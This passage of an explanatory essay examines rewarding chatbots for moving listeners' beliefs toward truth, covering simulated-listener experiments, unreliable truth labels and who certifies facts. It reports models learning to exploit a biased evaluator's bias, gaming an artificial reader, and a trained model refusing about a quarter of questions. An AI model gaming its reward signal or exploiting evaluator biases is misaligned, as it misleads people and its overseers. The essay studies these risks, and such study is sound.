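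Five people then judged answers to 100 questions in what looked like a trivia game with a teammate. The researchers left out the questions these people could already answer. The judges accepted 32 of 42 wrong answers from the original model and 17 of 41 from the trained one. They accepted 31 of 37 right answers from the original model and 30 of 37 from the trained one. Five judges is very few, but the difference on wrong answers is large, and acceptance of right answers barely changed.

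The researchers also trained a model on correctness alone, which helped less than training on the listener's reaction. The simulated listener gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 54% of the time with the original Mistral-7B model, 58% after training on correctness and 74% after training on the listener's reaction. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions that the models hadn't trained on, truthfulness was 0.27 for the original model, 0.39 after training on correctness and 0.55 after training on the listener's reaction.

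Some of this came from refusing to answer. The original model declined fewer than 1% of the trivia questions, and the trained model declined about 25%. When asked about a hit single by Diana Ross, the original model correctly said "Upside Down", while the trained one said it wasn't familiar with her work. The trained model could also be rude when it was right. It gave December as the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, put its confidence at 100% and added "Duh". The researchers concede that people might not want a teammate like this.

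The listener in this experiment learns whether to trust an answer, but doesn't necessarily learn the correct one. When asked which Michelle Pfeiffer film a Coolio song helped promote, the trained model suggested a Batman film and said it wasn't sure. A sensible listener would reject that answer but still not know that the film was *Dangerous Minds*.

### Text that helps people forecast

In their work on linguistic calibration, Band and colleagues allowed for degrees of belief. They wanted a model whose paragraphs would make its readers calibrated, meaning that readers who were 70% confident would be right 70% of the time.

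The researchers began with Llama 2 7B, a small model that rarely expresses doubt. For each topic, Llama wrote many paragraphs, and a stronger model merged them into a one-paragraph summary that included how often each claim had come up. If nine in ten paragraphs named the same band, for instance, the summary could name it with 90% confidence. The researchers then trained Llama to write paragraphs like these summaries.

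The researchers then used reinforcement learning with the logarithmic score. They built an artificial reader from two small models to turn a paragraph into probabilities. The first lists every possible answer mentioned in the paragraph, and the second assigns a probability to each. They added a penalty for probabilities that didn't sum to one. They also penalized the model being trained for drifting too far from its starting point, because a model trained hard enough against an artificial reader may learn to write paragraphs that work only on that reader.

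People then read the finished paragraphs and had to forecast the answers without using their own knowledge. The comparison model was trained by reinforcement learning to state correct facts.

| Human readers of text from | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained for correct facts | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| Calibrated model before reinforcement learning | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| Calibrated model after reinforcement learning | 60.1% | 0.116 |

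Calibration error is the average gap between how sure readers are and how often they are right. Readers who were completely certain every time and right 59.6% of the time would have a calibration error of 0.404, exactly the figure in the first row of the table. The fact-trained model therefore apparently left its readers certain of every answer. The calibrated model's readers got about as many answers right and had a much better idea of which answers to doubt.

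The benefit carried over to new subjects but shrank. On biomedical questions written by experts, tested with a simulated reader, calibration error was 0.342 for the calibrated model and 0.620 for the fact-trained one. The reader was right only 39% of the time, so the text was still far too confident. GPT-4, a much larger model, led the simulated reader to more correct trivia answers than the calibrated model did (78% against 65%), but its text was worse at showing which claims to doubt (calibration error of 0.220 against 0.108).

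Band and colleagues point out that many of their model's statements of confidence are plain percentages, which are hard to misread. They leave open how well a simulated reader's interpretation of vaguer phrases would match a person's. Their readers also had no reason to resist, because they had no stake in the trivia answers, unlike a parent who is frightened of a vaccine.

Abdulhai and colleagues came to the problem from research on deception and cite neither project. The LACIE researchers later trained models in the listener's role.

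### Training the listener

Honesty helps a speaker persuade a listener who believes true claims and rejects false ones. Language models that haven't been trained to do this often fail at both. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) cites earlier work in which models often changed their answers when asked if they were sure, whether the original answer was right or wrong.

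The researchers had two models argue over trivia questions for up to four turns. One tried to persuade by logic, emotional appeal or claims of expertise, and the other had instructions to be either agreeable or stubborn. At each turn the models produced several replies, so every question grew into a tree of possible conversations. A reply scored a point if its answer was right, plus a point for every right answer further along its branches. A model could therefore earn credit just for saying "I disagree" if that led to the right answer later. The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring reply, using equal numbers of cases where giving way was right and where it was wrong.

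The balanced training raised average accuracy across three models from 48.9% to 63.9% on a test with a balanced mix of good and bad persuasion. Models trained only to resist persuasion refused corrections they should have accepted. Before the balanced training, when a strong and a weak model debated, the pair's accuracy differed by 8.7 points depending on which spoke first. The training mostly closed that gap and raised average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2%.

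The researchers also looked at what made the trained listener change its answer. The listener compared the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and the alternative, and largely ignored how confident the other speaker sounded. This protects well against bluster, but it is a problem for a truth-directed reward because such a listener would be hard to convince of a surprising truth. A persuader trained against it would earn the most reward from truths the listener already finds plausible.

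### Where simulated listeners fail

In all of these training runs, models supplied the reward. People took part only at the end, when they rated conversations or tested finished models. None of the groups rewarded a model for making live people's beliefs more accurate.

Speed is a bigger reason than cost to train with a simulated listener. At the $20 an hour that Barnes assumed, 9,700 ten-minute conversations with people would cost about $32,000, which any large AI company could afford. But PPO needs new conversations from each updated version of the model, and Abdulhai and colleagues collected their samples in batches of 1,024. With people, training would have to stop and wait for each batch. A simulated listener also makes it possible to measure beliefs after every utterance, and it lets the model try out lies in training without misleading real people.

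But the model that estimates the listener's beliefs can get them wrong, as it seems to have done with the charity donor. In a nutrition conversation that Abdulhai and colleagues print in full, the patient begins with correct beliefs about all five ways to get more energy. The patient's first message asks about protein and expresses no interest in giving up carbohydrates or exercising. The nutritionist's reply discusses only protein. The model then reports that the patient has stopped believing in the benefits of water, exercise and cutting out carbohydrates. (The answer key for this conversation oddly counts cutting out all carbohydrates as a way to boost energy.) The reported beliefs now match the patient's preferences exactly, so the model seems to have recorded those preferences as beliefs.

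Abdulhai and colleagues call the nutritionist moderately deceptive and attribute this to a hedged remark about carbohydrates, but the patient's recorded belief about carbohydrates changes three utterances before that remark. The final score also counts the patient as not believing in exercise, even though the nutritionist has just listed it among the "proven methods". The researchers acknowledge that their measure can mislead when a listener misinterprets the speaker. They say that their listener is rational and avoids this problem, but this conversation suggests otherwise.

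A speaker can also learn little from a listener who is too trusting. Abdulhai and colleagues assume a listener who believes almost every stated fact, so the quickest way to correct a mistake is to state the fact, and evidence adds nothing. The house seller may have learned to tell the truth, but it had little reason to learn how to convince a buyer who doubts it. The vaccine chatbot needs to be able to convince doubters, because a hesitant parent has usually heard "it's safe" before.

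Even when training against a simulated listener works, the simulation may predict people badly. In the LACIE experiment, the simulated listener accepted 76% of the original Mistral model's right answers but only 55% of the trained model's, which looked like a serious drawback. People accepted 84% and 81%, a much smaller drop, which the researchers found only because they ran the human test.

The worst case is a listener with a consistent bias, because training will teach the model to exploit it. *Tall Tales at Different Scales* describes experiments in which language models trained by systematically biased evaluators learned to produce falsehoods aimed at that bias, even though the training goal looked harmless. With a truth-directed reward, the label limits the damage on the claims it covers, since a model earns no reward for moving the listener away from the right answer, but the model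 can still earn reward by using the bias to move the listener toward that answer. If the belief-reading model is the biased one, the score can rise while the listener learns nothing.

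## Where the true answers come from

Even a designer who could read a listener's beliefs perfectly couldn't calculate the reward without the correct answers. Suppose a mother's credence in "this vaccine prevents most cervical cancers" rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Her belief shifts by 0.3 whether or not the claim is true, but the reward is 0.3 if the truth label is 1 and −0.3 if it is 0. Without a label, the designer doesn't know whether to encourage or discourage the conversation. Rewarding only the size of the shift would train the chatbot to move people in whichever direction they move most easily.

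Designers can get labels from at least seven sources.

| Source of the label | What it covers | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer keys | Exam, trivia and textbook questions | None once the key exists | Cheap to reuse, expensive to write well |
| Facts fixed by the experimenter | Invented houses, charities and games | None | Almost nothing |
| Forecasts that later resolve | Events with a clear outcome by a set date | Days to years | Low, apart from the wait |
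| Expert consensus | Questions a field has studied for a long time | Often years | Many hours of expert time |
| Professional fact-checks | Public claims that somebody found suspicious | Hours to weeks | A journalist's working time |
| Fact-checking by another model | Almost any factual claim | Seconds | Very low |
| The trained model's own best estimate | Anything the model can answer | None | Almost nothing |

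### Answer keys and invented facts

Trivia and exam questions come with answers, which makes them convenient for experiments, but the answer keys contain mistakes. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test for models, contain errors. On a similar Arabic test, wrong keys limit the best achievable score to about 96%.

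Answer keys are less reliable for harder questions. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to challenge the best models. For *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues had specialists review all of them with help from models. The reviewers passed only 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and set aside the other 689 as uncertain. Some of the repairs fixed bad wording rather than a wrong answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) gives a more direct count for physics. It reports that the official answer was wrong or physically impossible in 16 of 99 closely reviewed questions.

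Errors in the labels used for a reward can make the trained model less accurate, as an experiment with the medical benchmark MedCalc-Bench shows. The benchmark tests whether models can calculate risk scores from patients' notes. Its creators produced the labels by using GPT-4 to extract the details and scripts to do the sums. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, found that at least 27% of the test labels were probably wrong or impossible to calculate from the notes. They then ran the same reinforcement learning twice, once with the original labels and once with labels they had recomputed. On cases that physicians had worked out themselves, the model trained on the recomputed labels scored 13.5 percentage points higher. The experiment did not involve persuasion, but a reward for moving beliefs toward truth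 would depend on its labels in the same way.

Mistakes in answer keys also spread. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes wrong answers carried over from earlier tests into later ones, sometimes into many variants of the same question.

Facts fixed by the experimenter avoid these problems. An invented house has a garage because the experimenter wrote that it does, so the label can't be wrong. This only works for claims about the invented house. Abdulhai and colleagues' odd label about carbohydrates could be wrong because it was about real bodies. It is an open question whether honesty learned on invented houses would carry over to a chatbot that discusses a real vaccine.

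### Forecasts and expert consensus

A question about the future gets its label from events, which no designer can misremember or fake. Errors come mostly from loose wording, such as asking whether a drug will be "widely available" by June. The main problem is the wait. A chatbot that discusses next winter's flu season can't be rewarded until the winter is over, and by then its developer may have replaced it. Designers can shorten the wait by asking about events that happened too recently for the model to have read about them, although the supply is limited. A single outcome is also weak evidence of whether a forecast was reasonable, so the designer needs many questions.

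The obvious label for the safety of an established vaccine is the consensus of relevant experts. The error rate of that consensus is hard to state because there is usually nothing better to check it against. Expert consensus has been wrong before. Most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid until the 1980s, when two Australian researchers linked them to a bacterium. A chatbot trained to move beliefs toward the earlier consensus would have persuaded patients to reject the right answer.

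Often there is no consensus to use. One reason Zhai and colleagues give for leaving a question uncertain is that their experts still disagreed about it. More than a quarter of the exam ended up in the uncertain group, even though people had written every question to have one definite answer.

### Professional fact-checks

Fact-checkers work on the claims people argue about, but they can't cover many of them. According to *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), more than 400 organisations together publish about 110,000 checks a year. By comparison, users of the social network X made about 1.56 million English-language requests for fact-checks to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity in eight months of 2025.

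Two organisations also rarely check the same claim. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) collected 118,112 fact-checks by 39 organisations and found only 2,977 claims that more than one had examined. Where checks do overlap, published figures on agreement range from excellent to poor. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) found 97.9% average agreement on posts to which users had linked several professional checks. *FACTors* summarises earlier work in which two American organisations agreed on 49 of 77 claims and Brazilian ones on 97 of 142.

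The largest comparison of fact-checkers' verdicts found many differences in ratings but only one real contradiction. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, matched 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked. The two gave identical ratings to 69.6% of them. The researchers reviewed the mismatches by hand and attributed all but one to different rating scales, slightly different claims, or differences in focus or timing. In one mismatch, Snopes rated as false a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise in 2022, while PolitiFact rated it mostly false because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up.

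A human reader can see that the two agree about the pay rise, but a training program can't if it reads only the rating and not the researchers' explanations. When Lee and colleagues merged "mostly true" with "true" and "mostly false" with "false", the ratings still differed for about a quarter of the claims.

Fact-checkers agree much less when they don't choose the claims themselves. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with fact-checking experience to mark about 300 claims from chatbots' answers on politics as true or false. Their agreement was 0.39, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. They disagreed mostly about how strict to be. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a legitimacy problem, and experts who know the same facts can still differ on whether enough states say so to count as "most".

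Another weakness of professional fact-checks as training labels is that most of the verdicts are "false". *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) uses 2,159 PolitiFact verdicts, of which 1,958 are false or mostly false. A chatbot trained on that set could ignore each claim's content and lower everyone's credence by 0.30. It would earn 0.24 per claim on average, compared with 0.30 for a chatbot that always moved people the right way.

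This habit of casting doubt on every claim would be useless outside the training set. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied posts that X users had asked Grok to verify in early 2026. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true, so a chatbot that cast doubt on all of them would do slightly more harm than good. Designers can prevent the habit by training on equal numbers of true and false claims, but they would have to find many of the true ones elsewhere.

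### Models as fact-checkers

A second model can label almost anything in seconds, and researchers already use models this way. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) used a Perplexity model with web access to rate the accuracy of 95,705 claims, far more than a team of people could have checked.

Fact-checkers often disagree with one another, and models agree with them about as often as they agree among themselves. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, first compared them on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. A later version, which Wack and Warren cite, used 188 posts and found a narrower gap, with 57.9% agreement for Grok and 59.3% among the fact-checkers.

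The two chatbots agreed on 52.6% of posts, and on only 13.6% did one rate the post true and the other false. The other disagreements must have involved intermediate verdicts. This fits Wack and Warren's own check, in which Perplexity confirmed 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones, excluding posts it couldn't resolve.

Wilde and colleagues also built an AI judge and compared it with their experts' final labels. It scored 0.69 on a measure where 1 means it labeled every true and false claim as the experts did. Some of the judge's apparent errors were the experts' errors. It had seemed too quick to call claims false, but when a senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had rejected and the experts had accepted, 60% of the rejections were correct or at least debatable.

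How accurately a model checks facts depends heavily on the evidence it is given. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) compared nine systems, from random guessing to language models, on four sets of claims. Accuracy was 14 to 22 percentage points higher when the systems got evidence selected by people instead of search results. On climate claims from social media, the language models were less accurate with search results than without them. Those models were two versions of Llama 3.1, from 2024, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reaches a similar conclusion, based on 15 models and more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims.

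This makes models least reliable on new claims, before anyone has written good evidence for them to find. In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began putting claims to several chatbots just before publishing its own checks, and found multiple errors, especially about breaking news. Testing before publication matters because a chatbot that searches the web afterwards may just repeat the published check, so some of the measured agreement between models and fact-checkers could be copying.

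The easiest label to get is the trained model's own judgment, which may be quite good on ordinary questions. Wilde and colleagues' judge checked answers from four leading models of May 2026 and marked between 0.85% (OpenAI's GPT-5.5) and 4.30% (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7) of their claims as false. Those rates are lower than MMLU's share of faulty questions, though a model answering freely can stick to claims it has high confidence in.

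But a model that supplies its own labels gets full reward for spreading its own mistakes, and nothing in the training corrects them. The labels can also drift. Wei and colleagues' prosecutor got worse at recognising its own inventions during training. If its judgements had also been the labels, it would have started getting rewarded for each invention it came to accept. A designer could prevent the drift by recording the model's answers before training starts.

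The model's answers are probably more useful for finding errors in other labels. Zhai and colleagues found that models' confidence was strongly associated with flaws in the exam's questions and answers. A confident answer that differs from the key is a good reason to send the question to an expert.

### What a wrong label costs

Suppose a chatbot moves each listener's credence by 0.30 toward the label, and a share e of the labels is wrong. Listeners gain 0.30 in accuracy when the label is right and lose 0.30 when it is wrong, so the average gain is

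0.30 × (1 − e) − 0.30 × e = 0.30 × (1 − 2e)

With 5% of labels wrong, the average gain falls only from 0.30 to 0.27, but if 1,000 people each ask one question, 50 of them end up further from the truth than they started. The training records won't show this, because the program compares beliefs with the same wrong labels and records a reward of 0.30 every time. If 27% of the labels were wrong, the average gain would be 0.14, and the chatbot would mislead 270 of the 1,000 people.

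The formula gives the same average whether the errors are scattered or bunched together. Suppose the 1,000 questions cover 20 subjects, 50 questions each. If the 50 wrong labels are scattered at random, a person who asks ten questions about vaccines has about a three-in-a-million chance of being misled on most of them. If all 50 wrong labels are about vaccines, that person is misled on all ten. The false beliefs will also support one another, so the person is less likely to notice that something is wrong.

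Errors that cluster in one topic are also easier for a model to learn. If the labels are consistently wrong about vaccines, the model may learn the error and extend it to vaccine questions outside the training set. Scattered errors have no pattern, so a model can only memorize them one by one, and the correct labels around them train it against doing so.

Real label errors tend to cluster because they have common causes. MedCalc-Bench used a separate script for each type of risk score, so a faulty script could make every label of that type wrong. The errors of ChatGPT 3.5, an early chatbot, clustered on true headlines. In an experiment that *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyses, it labelled 90% of false headlines false, but it also labelled 20% of true ones false and gave an answer of "unsure" for another 65%.

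A wrong label does more harm when the persuader is stronger. If a true claim is labeled false, a chatbot that shifts credence by 0.05 moves a listener from 0.50 to 0.45, still open to checking, while one that shifts it by 0.40 leaves the listener at 0.10, who may well act on the mistake. The stronger chatbot also does more good when its labels are right, so whether the extra strength is worthwhile depends on the error rate.

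*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) provides numbers for this trade-off. People took a quiz with two possible answers per question while a partner, either a paid human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for an answer the researchers had picked.

| Partner | Quiz takers who followed it to the right answer | Quiz takers who followed it to the wrong answer |
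|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 85.1% | 35.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |

Quiz takers were more likely to choose the assigned answer when Claude replaced the human persuader, by 3.5 percentage points when that answer was right and 10.3 when it was wrong. If the assigned answers came from a key with 5% errors, quiz takers would still score about 2.8 points higher with Claude than with a human. That advantage would disappear at an error rate of about 25%, and above that rate they would do worse with Claude. The experiment may understate the danger, because the researchers warned quiz takers that their partner's advice might not be helpful.

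### Claims that are neither simply true nor simply false

The formula needs a number for every claim, but some verdicts don't translate into one. Altuncu and colleagues sort fact-checks into six ratings, including "misleading" and "unverifiable". The story of the doctor who died shortly after a COVID-19 vaccination was true but misleading. Labeling it 1 would reward a chatbot for spreading it, and labeling it 0 would reward the chatbot for persuading people that the doctor hadn't died.

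True claims that mislead may be common. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* also reports ratings by GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, of how misleading the claims in its PolitiFact set were, on a scale from 0 to 1. False claims averaged 0.895, mostly true ones 0.545 and true ones 0.369. The exact figures are unreliable, because only 67 claims were rated true and an earlier run with a different GPT model gave them 0.656. As with the bathrooms and bedrooms, the designer can list the conclusion people are likely to draw as a separate claim. For example, "a doctor died after vaccination" gets a truth score of 1, and "this vaccine often kills healthy people" gets a 0.

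Even a claim marked "true" may not be well supported. Wilde and colleagues told their experts to mark a claim false only when evidence clearly contradicted it, and true otherwise, including when the evidence was ambiguous. This rule is sensible for judging whether a chatbot made a mistake, but it would produce poor truth labels for training, because it would reward a chatbot for making people certain of claims that nobody had refuted.

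Other claims are true one month and false the next. A vaccine may have no known serious side effects in March and one in June. Wilde and colleagues therefore judge each claim as of the date of the answer, and a designer can store a date with every label and recheck the old ones. But after a label is corrected, the model still has to be retrained, and the correction doesn't reach the people it has already persuaded.

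When no label is reliable, the designer can decline to give one. Ye and colleagues let their models answer that the notes didn't contain enough information, and kept a recomputed label only if at least four of five runs agreed on it.

Whether a label is reliable enough to use depends on how bad it is to mislead someone. If misleading one person is as bad as informing another is good, the formula implies using any label that is more likely right than wrong, but if it is nine times as bad, the label's chance of being wrong must be below 10%. Few of the sources above can be relied on to be that accurate on disputed questions, even if whoever controls the labels doesn't deliberately abuse them.

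If designers drop the label for a claim, they still have to decide what to reward when a listener brings the subject up. Setting the label to 0.5, to mean "nobody knows," would reward the chatbot for talking people out of well-founded opinions. Leaving the claim off the list would let the chatbot say anything about the subject without penalty. Designers could instead penalize any change in the listener's belief, which would stop the chatbot from pushing a view but would also discourage it from sharing useful evidence. Some researchers hope to avoid needing labels for such questions by having models debate them in front of a judge. This reward doesn't apply to questions of value with no agreed answer, such as how much say a twelve-year-old should have in her own vaccination.

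## Who decides what counts as true

A training program has no access to the facts, only to the truth label. For a single claim with the label 1, where b₀ and bₙ are again the listener's credences before and after the conversation, the reward under linear distance is

(1 − b₀) − (1 − bₙ) = bₙ − b₀

If a claim is labeled 1, for true, the truth-directed reward is the listener's belief shift toward the claim, which is also what an assigned-position reward measures when a developer wants people to accept the claim. If the label is 0, the sign flips, and the reward is the same as one for persuading people to reject the claim. So a certifier who labels claims according to what they would like people to believe has turned a truth-directed reward into an assigned-position reward. Every conversation gets the same score under both rewards, so training produces the same chatbot. Switching to squared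 error or the logarithmic score doesn't help, because if the label is always 1, the credence that earns the most reward is also 1, however weak the evidence.

A certifier is captured when someone uses its authority to spread beliefs that suit them. They need to control only a few labels. If they control 10 out of 1,000, an auditor who checks 100 at random will miss all ten about a third of the time, and a single bad label looks like an ordinary mistake. The chatbot's accuracy on the other 990 claims also gives people good reason to trust it on these ten. Unlike a captured certifier, an honest one would change a label if the evidence changed, but nobody can see that difference in the training data. Any protection has to come from the choice of certifier and the rules it works under.

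### The Truthful AI proposal

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) is an early and detailed proposal for institutions that would judge what AI systems say. Its standard is meant to apply without anyone having to prove harm or work out what an AI believes. It targets "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false.

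In one version of the test, human evaluators and a group of benchmark AI systems each give a statement an accuracy score between 0 and 1. The statement is negligent if both scores fall below a set threshold. Suppose a chatbot tells parents in March that a vaccine has no serious side effects, and investigators find one in June. Evaluators who know about the June finding might give the statement 0.1, while benchmark systems with only March's information give it 0.8. The statement is false but not negligent, because the benchmark score is above the threshold.

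Evans and colleagues describe two kinds of institution. A certification body would test a whole system before release, and an adjudication body would rule on individual statements after someone challenged them. On questions that the evaluators can't settle, a confident claim such as "a high minimum wage does not reduce employment" would count as negligent, but a properly hedged one would not. Evans and colleagues would even let an AI say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees.

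One objection is that people also disagree about which questions are unsettled. A partisan may see the other side's doubts as bad faith and reject even a hedged claim. Evans and colleagues call a question settled when the vast majority of those who investigate it thoroughly agree, but people can still disagree about who counts as a thorough investigator.

They also want evaluators to understand a subject at least as well as the AI they are judging. In 2021 they could assume that a group of human experts would outperform AI on almost all questions, but that is no longer a safe assumption. Evaluators who know less than the AI must either penalise correct answers they can't verify or take the AI's word for them.

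Evans and colleagues themselves describe how capture could happen. In a politicised field, someone appoints sympathetic judges, who make slanted rulings. Later judges follow those rulings as precedent, or rely on AI systems that the same body has approved as truthful, so the slant outlasts the people who introduced it. They suggest treating any rule that forbids an AI to express an opinion, even with caveats, as a warning sign.

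Capture would do more harm under a truth-directed reward than under the standard they proposed. Their standard would still let a chatbot tell people that the adjudicators would probably call a claim false and then give the evidence for the claim. A truth-directed reward would penalize the chatbot if that evidence persuaded people, even with the caveat. If the label is 0 and a hedged argument raises the listener's credence from 0.2 to 0.4, the chatbot loses 0.2. The reward also trains the chatbot to move people's beliefs toward the label, whatever it is, while the standard only discourages certain statements. Critics of truthfulness standards add that an official certificate could make matters worse, because people who would otherwise have learned to doubt chatbots would trust a certified one.

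### Developers and scientific bodies

By default, the developer labels claims as true or false, because training can't start without those labels. The developer knows the system best and can correct a wrong label the same day. But it also has an obvious incentive to mislabel claims about its own products, lawsuits or safety record, and outsiders rarely see the labels.

A company can try to avoid this problem by deferring to scientific bodies, as Facebook did during the pandemic. In February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization (WHO) and others, it added the claim that COVID-19 was man-made to the list of false claims it removed from its platforms. The list also included the claim that vaccines cause autism. On 26 May it stopped removing posts that called the virus man-made, citing continuing investigations and the advice of public health experts. Earlier that month, a group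 of scientists writing in *Science* had called for a proper investigation of both a natural origin and a laboratory accident.

Facebook stopped labeling the claim that the virus was man-made as false, but it did not declare the claim true, and the origin of the virus is still in dispute. Even if the claim turns out to be false, the February label overstated the evidence against it. Facebook's list also included the claim that vaccines cause autism, which researchers had tested in very large studies. Nothing comparable existed for the origin of the virus. Anyone who had trained a chatbot on the list that spring would have rewarded it equally for making people certain that either claim was false. Many people also confused the claim that the virus was man-made with the claim that it escaped from a laboratory, which could have happened even if nobody made it.

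Scientific bodies are at their best on questions like the safety of an established vaccine, where they have good data and have long checked one another's work. Their main weakness is that they also have to tell the public what to do, and they can give advice more confidently than the evidence justifies. In March 2020 the WHO posted on social media, as a "FACT", that COVID-19 was not airborne. In 2021 it changed its guidance to say that people can catch the virus by breathing in particles that hang in the air. Evans and colleagues mention that a strict truthfulness standard might hinder, for example, a health agency that wanted an AI to tell people in mid-2020 that the virus was airborne.

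Some listeners will also reject whoever certifies what is true. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, draw on transcripts of people who believed conspiracy theories arguing with a chatbot called DebunkBot. One participant told the chatbot that they were "not as quick to trust official government sources" as it was. Rewarding a chatbot for moving such a listener toward the truth would encourage it to hide its sources.

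### Governments

A government can compel witnesses and pay for large studies, and in a democracy voters can remove it if it abuses the power to decide what counts as true. But it has more to gain than most certifiers from deciding what people believe, particularly about the government itself.

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires it not to manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

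Few people would object to the order's truth-seeking principle as written, but its examples reveal more about what it counts as true. In one, a model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them. Anyone could label that as inaccurate. But the order also counts the use of concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as part of DEI, which it blames for displacing the commitment to truth. Researchers study and debate questions such as whether unconscious bias affects hiring, and treating the concept as a distortion settles part of that debate in advance.

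The order applies only to what the government buys, and it allows vendors to meet some of its neutrality requirements by disclosing how they have instructed and tested a model. In the guidance that followed, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told agencies to obtain documentation from vendors and to give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. The guidance has no procedure for deciding who is right when an agency and a vendor disagree about a fact.

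In practice, the customer decides what counts as true. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a contract clause that lets the government withhold payment if it "reasonably determines" that a contractor has broken the principles and the contractor doesn't fix the problem in time. If the government reports repeated inaccurate or misleading answers, the contractor must correct them at its own expense, and the possible remedies include "additional training or tuning". The clause doesn't require a persuasive model or prescribe a reward, but if a contractor retrains a model to satisfy the government, an official's view of a disputed fact could become a training label.

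The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, drafted a similar clause. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and three other groups objected that the draft never explained how to measure "historical accuracy" or "objectivity", yet allowed the government to test models against its own benchmarks and end contracts over the results (EPIC, 2026). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that complained about the draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

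The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA removed most of the language about unbiased AI principles and now asks contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that answers factually. But the government kept the right to test for truthfulness and for "other factors determined by the Government". It can also suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with the problem. The clause overrides any of the contractor's policies or terms of service that conflict with it, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The standard is now less ideological, but GSA still has wide discretion over how to apply it.

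The Pentagon has kept the original wording. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a 20 October memo that calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplies contract templates. All these documents set out powers, but none reports an agency using those powers to change a factual answer.

China's rules include an openly political test. Article 4 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) begins by requiring AI services to adhere to "core socialist values" and not to incite subversion of state power. The requirement for accuracy is weaker. A draft from April 2023 required generated content to be true and accurate, but the final version requires only that providers take effective measures to improve accuracy.

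The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, sets safety requirements for these services. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated it, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. An earlier set of requirements, also translated by CSET, calls for a keyword library, a bank of questions for testing a model's answers and another for testing whether it refuses to answer.

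A certifier can influence beliefs without writing any false labels by refusing to label some claims. It could leave every embarrassing subject off the list of claims, so that people keep their mistaken beliefs about those subjects.

### Fact-checkers

Professional fact-checkers usually publish their reasons and sources along with their verdicts, so outsiders can dispute the verdicts. Few developers do this for their training labels. The main objection to relying on fact-checkers is that they have wide discretion over which claims to check, which experts to ask and how strictly to read a sentence.

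Critics say PolitiFact read one statement by Donald Trump strictly and one by Joe Biden loosely. Trump said that there had been "no guns whatsoever" at the Capitol riot of January 2021, and Biden said that people vaccinated against COVID-19 cannot spread it. A few counterexamples make both statements false if they are read strictly, but on a loose reading they mean "hardly any guns" and "hardly any spread".

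One reply is that the wording differs, because "whatsoever" signals that the claim is meant literally. The critics aren't convinced, since "cannot" is already strong enough to rule out even one case. Evans and colleagues suggest a method that would leave less to the checker's judgement. Evaluators would score each possible reading of a sentence, then weight each score by how likely listeners are to understand the sentence that way. Suppose 70% of people take "cannot spread it" to mean "is much less likely to spread it", which scores 0.8, and the other 30% take it literally, which scores 0. The sentence then scores 0.56. If the speaker had said "absolutely cannot" and only 20% took it loosely, it would score 0.16. A survey could supply the percentages.

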